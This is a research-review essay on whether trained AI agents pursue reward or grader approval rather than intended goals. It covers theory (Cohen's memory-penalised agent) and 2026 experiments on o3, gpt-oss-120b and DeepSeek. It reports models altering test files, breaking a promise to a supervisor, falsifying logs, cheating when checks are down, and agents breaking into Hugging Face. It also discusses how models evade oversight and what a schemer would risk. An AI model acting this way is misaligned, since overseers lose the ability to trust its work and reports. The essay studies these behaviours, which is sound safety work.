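A program can also store information in its internal states, so the 2021 version by Cohen and colleagues penalises these as well. It adds log₂ S to the memory used, where S is the number of states, because doubling the number of states has the same effect as adding one memory cell.

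The theorem uses the word *benign* for a world-model whose rewards match some feature of the real world that the agent can't influence, within the episode, by way of events outside the room. As β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. The proof has three steps:

1. After enough episodes, the agent's most probable model predicts the results of its own policy almost perfectly.
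2. If β is small enough, that model very probably ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate model does.
3. Any model that is this accurate but not benign uses *more* memory than a perfectly accurate one. The agent's model therefore has to be benign.

Cohen and colleagues prove the first two steps using known results about prediction. They assume the third, which they call the Space Requirements Assumption, on the grounds that modelling the room and the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone.

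This is plausible, but the harmful model may make small errors, while the model it competes with is perfect. A program could perhaps save memory by leaving out some detail of the operator's behaviour, then use that memory to track one process outside the room. The assumption is that this becomes impossible once the permitted error is small enough. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues found that among programs with above-median scores on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, memory use increased with the size of the environment. They present this only as a proof of concept. It shows that larger environments tend to need more memory, but it doesn't show that a slightly inaccurate program could never save enough memory to model one outside event.

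The penalty also affects accurate models. If the true model of the room needs 20 more cells than a crude one that leaves out the operator's mood, β = 0.01 makes its prior weight 10⁴⁰ times smaller. If each observation is 1% more likely under the true model, the agent needs about 9,300 observations before the two models have equal weight. The theorem guarantees that the agent will eventually use benign models, but it sets no limit on how long this takes and doesn't cover what the agent does before then.

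Even so, the design is a useful test of the dogmatism argument. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as a human, however severe the memory penalty, provided that it gives the truth some weight at the start and its initial uncertainty is finite. An extreme bias against one class of hypotheses is therefore compatible with at least human-level performance in the long run. But here the sealed room makes the unwanted hypotheses unnecessary for predicting rewards. In an open office, the unwanted hypothesis is true, so a bias against it would have to persist despite the evidence.

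A benign model also need not be distal. A model in which reward equals whatever the operator types, regardless of the quality of the work, is still benign because it involves nothing outside the room. The memory penalty limits where the agent will look for reward, but it does not determine whether the agent takes reward to depend on the quality of the work or on what the operator types. Cohen and colleagues accept that their agent has an incentive to produce convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise correct ones. They consider this failure tolerable because operators can discover the deception later and adjust the procedure.

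### What learning from text adds

Developers first train many current systems to predict a huge amount of human writing, and only then use reinforcement learning. The first stage, called *pretraining*, gives the agent something like a description language. In an efficient code, an idea that comes up with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so an idea that comes up once in a thousand times takes about 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million takes about 20.

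People often write about what they want, so a goal such as "give the user a correct answer" may have a short description after pretraining, even though specifying it from scratch would take an enormous number of bits. This should reassure designers who worry that a network could never represent what they intend. But people also write about exams, judges, ratings and software tests, so pretraining also shortens the description of "give the answer that the examiner will mark as correct".

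Suppose the intended goal takes 12 bits to express after pretraining and the examiner goal takes 15. The odds are then 8 to 1 for the intended goal. If the agent's instructions look like an exam paper, ideas about examiners become more likely, and the examiner goal might drop to 8 bits. The odds would then be 16 to 1 for the examiner goal. These numbers are invented, but they show why a pretrained network may not have a single fixed prior over goals, because the way a task is presented can change which goal is easier to express.

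Text also describes many cases in which a measure doesn't match what it is meant to measure, such as when students cheat in exams or patients hold thermometers against lamps. A network can learn from these cases that a good score is different from good work. It can't learn from them which of the two its own reward will follow, because they were written before it received any reward.

Pretraining therefore makes very large biases less likely in both directions, as long as description length is their only source. It removes the chess agent's protection by supplying a model of the Earth before reinforcement learning begins. It also supplies ideas about reward by then, which is why Turner gave up part of his argument about the order in which values form. The remaining difference is a few bits, and its size and direction are hard to predict from theory. Experiments can at least measure which goals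 networks learn when several fit their training equally well.

### Which goal a network learns when several fit

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the *training-compatible goal set* as the goals consistent with the training rewards, and assume that a trained agent learns one of them. If nobody disturbed the channel in training, the set includes both a high number on the box and a high number in the camera's image, so the assumption doesn't determine which of the two the agent learns.

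In the 2022 CoinRun experiment, the agent kept running to the right after the coin had been moved, which showed that a network can competently pursue an unintended goal. But the experiment involved only one pair of goals, so it is limited evidence about why networks learn one goal rather than another.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied that preference systematically. They trained agents to find an object in small mazes that changed every episode. The agent saw the maze as an image, received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The object always had the same colour and shape. If it was a red cross, for example, an agent could succeed by looking for red crosses, anything red, or any cross.

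The 12 training objects came in three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young trained one agent on each, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. To see what they had learned, Brown and Young put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which object each agent reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, including some with a colour and shapes that no agent had been trained to find, and ran 100 episodes for each pair.

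Nothing in the training required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Scores estimated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

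Shape influenced the choices more than colour. This agrees with earlier findings about convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network used here. The cross had the strongest effect, and black had the weakest. Training an agent on one feature sometimes changed how much it valued another feature that it had not been trained on.

Brown and Young then built a simple model to predict these preferences from an agent's training. It has ten adjustable parameters, one for each colour or shape, while the network has 4.8 million. A *saliency matrix* determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature. In the simplest case, where features don't affect one another, an object gets a share of the training goal's value in proportion to the squared saliency of the features it has in common with the goal.

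For example, suppose shape has a saliency of 2, colour has a saliency of 1, and training on a red cross gives it a value of 5. A blue cross then gets 4 because it shares the shape, and a red ring gets 1 because it shares the colour. The difference is 3, so the agent chooses the blue cross over the red ring about 95% of the time, even though its training never favoured one over the other.

The saliency matrix acts like the description language in the office example. It makes some goals easier to learn than others when the rewards don't distinguish them, and it comes from the network rather than the task. But Brown and Young could estimate the matrix, unlike the description language. After fitting their model only to agents trained on a single object, they could predict the preferences of agents trained on two.

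Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after learning the second. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more, and the second goal's new feature less, than they otherwise would have. This is some support for the idea that an early goal can hold back later ones. However, a version of the model that ignored the order of training predicted almost as well, so order accounted for only a small part of the differences between agents.

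These results also bear on the dogmatism argument. The networks were clearly biased towards shape and still learned to find their training objects. Evidently, a network can favour one of two goals that earn the same reward without failing at the task, and nobody has to design the bias. It is unclear whether such a bias could reach 18 bits, since odds of 95 to 5 correspond to only about four bits.

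There are two reasons not to apply the results directly to distal and proximal models. First, Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent. They attribute the preference for shape to the type of network, so it may not hold for others. Second, and more importantly, colour and shape are both properties of an object in the maze. No agent could see its reward, find the program that produced it, or act on that program. The experiment compared two goals in the world, so it did not test the choice disputed under assumption 3, which is between a goal in the world and a goal in the channel.

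The agents had also stopped learning by the time of the test. An agent that had learned to look for crosses would go on looking for them even if only red objects now earned a reward. Cohen's agent continues to learn, so one sheet of paper could overturn a bias of four bits. The maze results are closer to the situation Turner describes, in which training ends and the policy keeps whatever goals it has.

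In a further 190 training sequences, Brown and Young added a second object that had no effect on the reward. If the goal is a red cross and the other object is a red ring, going to anything red no longer works reliably. The rewards therefore count against the rival goal of reaching anything red, much as the correct reward that a designer types in while the lens is covered counts against a rival goal. But every reward still matches the number that the computer stores.

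A closer experiment would give the agent a screen that shows how well the task is going, a camera that reads the screen, and a way to put something between them. Researchers would leave the camera undisturbed during training, then make its reading differ from the number on the screen and see which of the two the agent tried to raise. REALab, a platform on which agents can corrupt their own feedback, might be suitable for this. Repeating the test with different networks and training histories would measure the bias that assumption 3 concerns, at least for agents of that size.

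## What experiments on language models show

Researchers who study an agent that learns from reward try to find out which model of its reward the agent acts on. This can differ from the model the agent concludes is true. For example, Turner argues that a robot may be certain that pressing a button brings reward and still keep putting trash in cans.

A researcher studying language models faces the same kind of problem as the agent. Suppose one model does what its users intend, while another does what it predicts its *grader* will reward. A grader is the person, program or model that scores a language model's output in training or testing. Whenever the grader rewards what the users intended, both models give the same answer, so the researcher can't tell which model is which from good answers alone.

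The researcher needs a case in which the model expects the grader and the users to want different things. This is easier to arrange than the paper test, because the researcher only has to change what the model believes about its grader, without interfering with a real reward channel.

The simplest way to test whether a model seeks reward is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) explains that this is unreliable because models may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, given as an illustration, a model chose what users prefer because it expected graders to reward that choice. The test always has its own grader besides the one described in the prompt, and a model that tries to please that grader can look just like one that serves its users.

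### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead use *synthetic document finetuning*. A language model writes thousands of news articles, company memos and academic papers that present an invented fact as true. The researchers then train the model they are studying to predict the text of these documents, and afterwards it often acts as if the fact were true.

The documents describe the preferences of four authorities: an automated grader that scores code during OpenAI's reinforcement learning, the people who use language models for programming, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European Union law called the "Digital Code Clarity Act". The law serves as a control because it should have little influence on a model that is writing code.

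The preferences concern three matters of style in the programming language Python:

- building a list in a single expression or with a loop
- putting text in single or double quotation marks
- handling errors gracefully or letting the program stop

None of these choices is better for the user in general, so a model should have little prior preference among them. The documents describe only what the authorities want, not how AI models behave, because a model could simply imitate any behaviour they described.

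Højmark and colleagues first tried teaching one preference at a time to models they had trained to please a particular authority, but this did not work. A model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law requires single-expression lists, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and wrote such lists. Similarly, a model that aims to serve users might infer their taste from the grader's.

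They therefore train two copies of each model on opposite pairs of beliefs. One copy learns that the grader prefers single-expression lists and users prefer loops, and the other copy learns the reverse. Each copy reads 9,200 documents, about 20 million words and parts of words. Both copies then write code for the same tasks. A shorter account by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure as

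grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is a feature, such as single-expression lists, and ¬f is its opposite. G is the grader and D is the opposing authority. The first term is how often the feature appears when the grader prefers it, and the second is how often it appears when the grader prefers the opposite.

If the two copies use single-expression lists in 70% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The model's existing tendency to use such lists largely cancels out because it affects both copies. A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both authorities or gives them equal weight.

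Percentage points are a poor unit when a feature is already very common or very rare. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore use the difference in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds that the feature appears. A rise from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by 4, and so does a rise from 98% to about 99.5%, so the two rises count as equal.

They take a large gap as evidence of *reward-seeking*, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. High reward alone doesn't count as reward-seeking, because a policy may earn it without representing reward.

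### Models that learned to please one authority

To test whether the gap detects what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model that anyone can download. They trained one to please users, one to please the grader, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it was trained to please. For the grader-pleasing version, the gap between grader and users was 81 points.

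On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version rather than the measure. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the training was least effective at teaching the model to please users. The user-pleasing version still leaned more towards users than the original did.

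That explanation is plausible, but it makes a single gap hard to interpret, because a model that has partly learned to serve its users can still seem to favour the grader. Comparing versions of the same model is safer, because if the documents about the grader happen to be more convincing than those about users, that should be true for both versions.

### The rise during o3's training

The main comparison of this kind uses OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in text before it answers. Højmark and colleagues studied four *checkpoints*, copies of the model that OpenAI had saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so they differ from the released o3.

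The four authorities form six pairs. Combining these with three features and two opposite sets of beliefs, the researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task. Ten of these kinds set the code in a morally awkward situation, such as one where the model could falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

The average gap grew in the grader's favour between the early and late checkpoints in every pairing that included the grader. The gaps among users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on the short Python tasks and on a task that involves a promise, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

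The rise might occur because later checkpoints absorb the documents better, or because they reason for longer and so have more chances to remember them. The stable gaps between the other authorities are some evidence against this, but weaker than they seem, because a model that cares equally about users and leadership will show a gap near zero between them however well it absorbs the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined these and several other explanations separately and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

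### A promise to a supervisor

Quotation marks are a harmless subject, so the researchers repeated the experiment using honesty instead. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences.

The model then gets a coding task that it can finish only with a certain editing tool. To get access to the tool, it must promise a supervisor never to use it. The researchers recorded how often it made the promise and then used the tool.

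| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Reinforcement learning increased the effect of the model's beliefs about the grader, rather than simply making the model less honest. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise less often than the early one. In a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, the effect of these beliefs was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

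Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate. The documents about a grader that rewards finished tasks therefore changed its behavior little, while those about an honest grader changed it a great deal. We would expect this if the model already assumed that its grader rewarded finished tasks. But both sets of documents also draw attention to honesty, which may have lowered the rates by itself. Højmark and colleagues suspect that it did, since the early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set. Comparing the two sets with each other is therefore more informative than comparing them with the original rate.

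### Models that learned to alter the tests

Højmark and colleagues also measured versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The reward depended on whether the code passed tests, and both models learned to alter the files that contained the tests.

| Model | Average grader gap before this training | Average grader gap after it |
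|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These averages cover the grader's pairings with users, leadership and EU law, for one feature (single-expression lists) on the short Python tasks. The gaps generally grew for the other features and tasks too, although Kimi K2.5's results were unclear on the task with the promise.

Højmark and colleagues note that cheating on tests and seeking reward don't imply each other, since a model might always skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader. The documents never mention altering test files, so a model that had learned only to alter them would have no reason to change how it writes lists when it learns about a grader's taste. The larger gap therefore suggests that training taught gpt-oss-120b something more general. Redwood Research already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b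 took up reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5 before anyone compared that impression with the gaps.

### Doubts about the method

The evidence for a rise during ordinary training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short and simple tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents and the training many times before they got reliable results. If they applied the method to a new model and found no gap, they wouldn't know whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the documents had failed. Even a model that states the invented fact correctly when asked may not recall it during a complicated task.

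Finetuning could change more than the intended belief, and the researchers did not compare the original and finetuned models across a broad range of unrelated prompts. They also trained only one copy for each setting. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%, but they trained these five copies on largely the same documents, using an earlier version of the method.

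The researchers tested only four authorities, so a model that favours the grader over users and leadership could still give more weight to something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

One reader asked whether the method works only because developers don't yet train models to discount invented documents. One of the researchers replied that such documents might stop working on more capable models, which could detect that the new facts don't fit the rest of what they have learned. He thought developers could probably train even current models to detect false facts.

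Another reader found it odd that company leaders would have a strict policy on quotation marks, and wondered whether this had made their wishes less persuasive. That might widen the gap at any one checkpoint, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap grew, since every checkpoint was given the same documents. The reader also expected safety training to strengthen the leadership's influence, and wanted researchers to look for a representation of the grader inside the network and test whether it causes the behaviour.

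In a similar experiment, Anthropic suppressed internal activity in its model Claude Fable 5 that corresponded to awareness of a grader. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. Anthropic described the changes as mostly superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic habits that graders encourage. The model's representation of the grader therefore affected its behaviour, but the experiment didn't show that suppressing it made the model markedly more or less dangerous.

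### A model that knew the errors of reward models

Anthropic used invented documents for a related purpose in its 2025 *auditing game*, in which investigators had to discover a model's hidden objective. Samuel Marks and colleagues taught the model that *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, give too high a score to answers with any of 52 particular features. They trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors, and the finished model also exploited the five they had left out.

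The model had apparently learned a general rule, to give answers that reward models score highly, rather than 47 separate habits. Separate habits would have given it no reason to exploit the other five errors, which it knew only as facts about reward models. But five is a small number, and some of those errors may have resembled the ones in the training.

This experiment shows that a language model can combine knowledge about its grader with a general tendency to please it. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces that combination, because the researchers chose the documents and exercises to produce it.

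The o3 checkpoints are more informative about ordinary training, since nobody had trained them to exploit a list of errors. They can't show how often training increases the tendency either, because that would require many independent training runs. But they show that a developer's own reinforcement learning can be enough to increase it.

### A hint about reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, published in 2026, examines checkpoints from the same kind of o3 run with a much simpler task. The model must output a number, and a block of text beside its instructions suggests that an odd number will earn reward, contrary to what the instructions require. The researchers recorded how often the model followed the hint and then varied the hint and the instructions.

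| What the researchers varied | What happened |
|---|---|
| The name of the number that an odd answer would raise | The model increasingly followed the hint for names such as "score" or "grade" over training, but not for "cost" or "loss" |
| The wording of the instructions | The rates changed a lot, but the late checkpoint always followed the hint more than the early one |
| How hard the hint was to read | The late checkpoint worked out a hint in a nearly unreadable programming language and then followed it |
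| A statement that following the hint would be misaligned or unwanted | The late checkpoint still followed it sometimes |
| A warning that someone would check some share of the answers | The model followed the hint less, but still did so when a check was almost certain |
| A warning that a person would read its reasoning if it disobeyed | The late checkpoint still followed the hint sometimes |

The model's behavior depended on whether the number was called a "score" or a "cost", so it was responding to whether a higher number would be good or bad. If the model had used the hint only because the hint was obvious, it should have followed the hint under both names.

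The warnings are harder to interpret because a model may not believe them. In some transcripts, the late checkpoint concluded that the threat of human review was a bluff, since nobody could read so much text. Its behaviour then depends on how it interprets the situation as well as on its goals. The researchers warn that they are measuring a bias towards one interpretation, because the model considers almost every possible reading of the prompt.

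### Why the motive remains unclear

Some people who saw the late checkpoint's reasoning concluded that it just wanted reward on the task in front of it, and found this reassuring. One of the researchers disagrees, saying "we can't tell what it is". A model might value reward for its own sake, or it might collect reward to protect another goal, for example because high scores make developers less likely to retrain it. Both kinds of model follow the hint, so the record doesn't separate these hypotheses either.

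Researchers would normally try to separate the proximal and distal models with a test in which a language model reveals its motive by being honest. But the late checkpoint responds to almost any mention of reward by reasoning at length about what the testers want it to think, so its answers support nearly any interpretation.

In the discussion of the post, a critic argued that the toy task already separates the proximal and distal models. In the critic's view, a language model with a secret long-term goal would be foolish to take such obvious bait, because taking it would reveal that something was wrong with the model. Only a language model that cared mainly about immediate reward would take it.

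The researcher replied that the bait might be worth taking even for a model with a long-term goal. Training for capabilities hadn't penalised this behaviour, and a model could correctly expect that developers who caught it would not substantially retrain it. The model might also pursue reward out of a strong habit that had served it well, without thinking about its long-term goal at all. The critic still thought a coherent schemer would avoid the risk.

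This disagreement is about what the model expects to lose if someone catches it. The toy task separates the motives only if the model believes that following the hint would endanger a long-term goal, and nobody has established that it does. The researcher doesn't think this model was pursuing such a goal, since it couldn't carry out long tasks. But he argues that its behaviour on the toy task doesn't rule one out, and that the same uncertainty will be more serious for models that can carry out long tasks.

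They also disagreed about why the released o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint. The critic thought that safety training had mostly removed the tendency. The researcher thought that o3 had partly learned to recognise tests for it, and pointed out that the released model still cheats on some real tasks.

A simpler account requires no drive towards reward. Psychologists use the term *demand characteristics* when people in an experiment guess its purpose and adjust their behaviour to fit. A language model has already learned about graders and tests from pretraining, so if guessing what the grader checks leads to higher scores, reinforcement learning will strengthen the guessing. In earlier tests by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the share of transcripts in which the model wrote that it was probably in a test rose from 2.0% at the early checkpoint to 20.6% at the late one. This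 account explains where the reasoning comes from without contradicting Turner, but it doesn't settle whether the habit of guessing eventually works like a goal.

### Cheating that depends on the check

In another group of experiments in 2026, researchers studied why models do things that only appear to complete a task, such as writing code that recognises the tests. They call this *task gaming*. It could come from a crude habit, a clumsy attempt to follow instructions, or concern about a grader, and the researchers looked for changes in the situation that would distinguish the last explanation from the first two.

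In one experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a web dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. The model knew that the automatic check was out of order. In 2 of 77 attempts, it submitted a version that was fast enough but drew the charts wrongly, after noting in its reasoning that the check wouldn't catch the error. The researchers restarted one of these attempts many times from just before the decision. When they added a message that the check was working again, the cheating disappeared. A message that the repair was still delayed had little effect, so the model was responding to whether the check worked, not just to a reminder of it.

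In another attempt at the same task, a busy computer made the timings unreliable, and the model concluded, without confirming it, that its code would be fast enough on a quieter machine. The researchers again restarted it from a fixed point. It submitted the unverified work in 73 of 96 attempts without the message about the check and in 55 of 57 with it. The model reasoned that it could try again if the check failed. The same model therefore cheated on the same task in one way that depended on the check and in another that didn't, and someone who saw only the finished work might not be able to distinguish them.

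The gpt-oss-120b model behaved differently depending on what it was told a grader would review. In one test, it had to guess a secret number from unreliable answers of "higher" or "lower", and it often cheated by reading the file that contained the number. It cheated much less when the researchers told it that a grader would review its commands. When they told it that a grader would review only a log of its guesses, it still cheated in 45 of 94 attempts, and in 26 of those it put false entries in the log.

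The researchers also gave DeepSeek v4 Pro a programming task with six tests, one of which wrongly treated 7 as not prime. An honest program would pass the other five. It earned 5/6 when the reward was the share of tests passed, and 0 when the reward required passing all of them. The model cheated more often under the all-or-nothing reward.

An agent that cared only about reward and expected no penalty would cheat under both rules, because 1 is more than 5/6. DeepSeek v4 Pro seems to weigh reward against other considerations, but not in a simple way. Changing the amount of partial credit made no difference, though the model apparently distinguished complete failure from partial success. The researchers speculate that it cheats more when the outcome seems unfair.

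A model's statements about its motives are a poor guide to them. Before cheating on the faulty test, DeepSeek v4 Pro often wrote that it wanted to pass. When the researchers repeatedly replaced such sentences with others, the rate of cheating fell by only about 5 percentage points, and the result was compatible with no effect. Some models gave false accounts of their work even though their reasoning showed no sign of a plan to do so. Changing the grader and observing whether the model's behavior changes therefore gives better evidence of its motives than reading its explanation.

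### Which link of the chain

When developers train a language model to write code, the reward channel begins with whatever the grader examines, such as test results or a written answer. The grader judges this, the judgement becomes a number, and the training program stores the number and uses it to update the model. The experiments concern different parts of this chain.

| Result | Link that it concerns |
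|---|---|
| Redwood Research's models alter the test files | what the grader examines |
| The gpt-oss-120b model falsifies its log of guesses | what the grader examines |
| The o3 checkpoints follow a grader's taste or keep a promise because of it | the grader's judgement |
| Anthropic's model exploits the errors of reward models | the grader's judgement |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro stops cheating when the check works again | the grader's judgement |
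| The late o3 checkpoint follows a hint about odd numbers | the rule that turns an answer into a number |

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

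A model that writes loops because it thinks a grader likes them is favouring the grader's judgement without seizing the memory cell that stores the reward or altering any other part of the channel. Even the models that altered the test files acted at the start of the channel and let the rest of it run as usual. Turner's proposed test requires a model to give up its task for the sake of reward, and the o3 checkpoint that broke its promise does not meet it because it also finished its task.

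These results are still evidence against the view that trained models will pursue only what their designers intended. They are also consistent with a model having the grader's judgement as a proximal goal. Cohen's argument that an agent would take control applies to a goal at any link of the channel, if the agent is capable enough and plans far enough ahead. But the tasks were mostly short, and none of them measured whether a model would try to keep control of its grader.

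The results also do not show whether a model's goal is a favourable judgement or the number that follows it, because in all of these experiments a better judgement would also have meant a higher number. To separate the two, researchers would have to let a model change the stored number without changing the grader's judgement. The faulty test with the number 7 came close to allowing this, because the model could read the program that wrote the reward to a file. But the researchers counted how often the model wrote code to satisfy the faulty test, not how often it tried to change the file.
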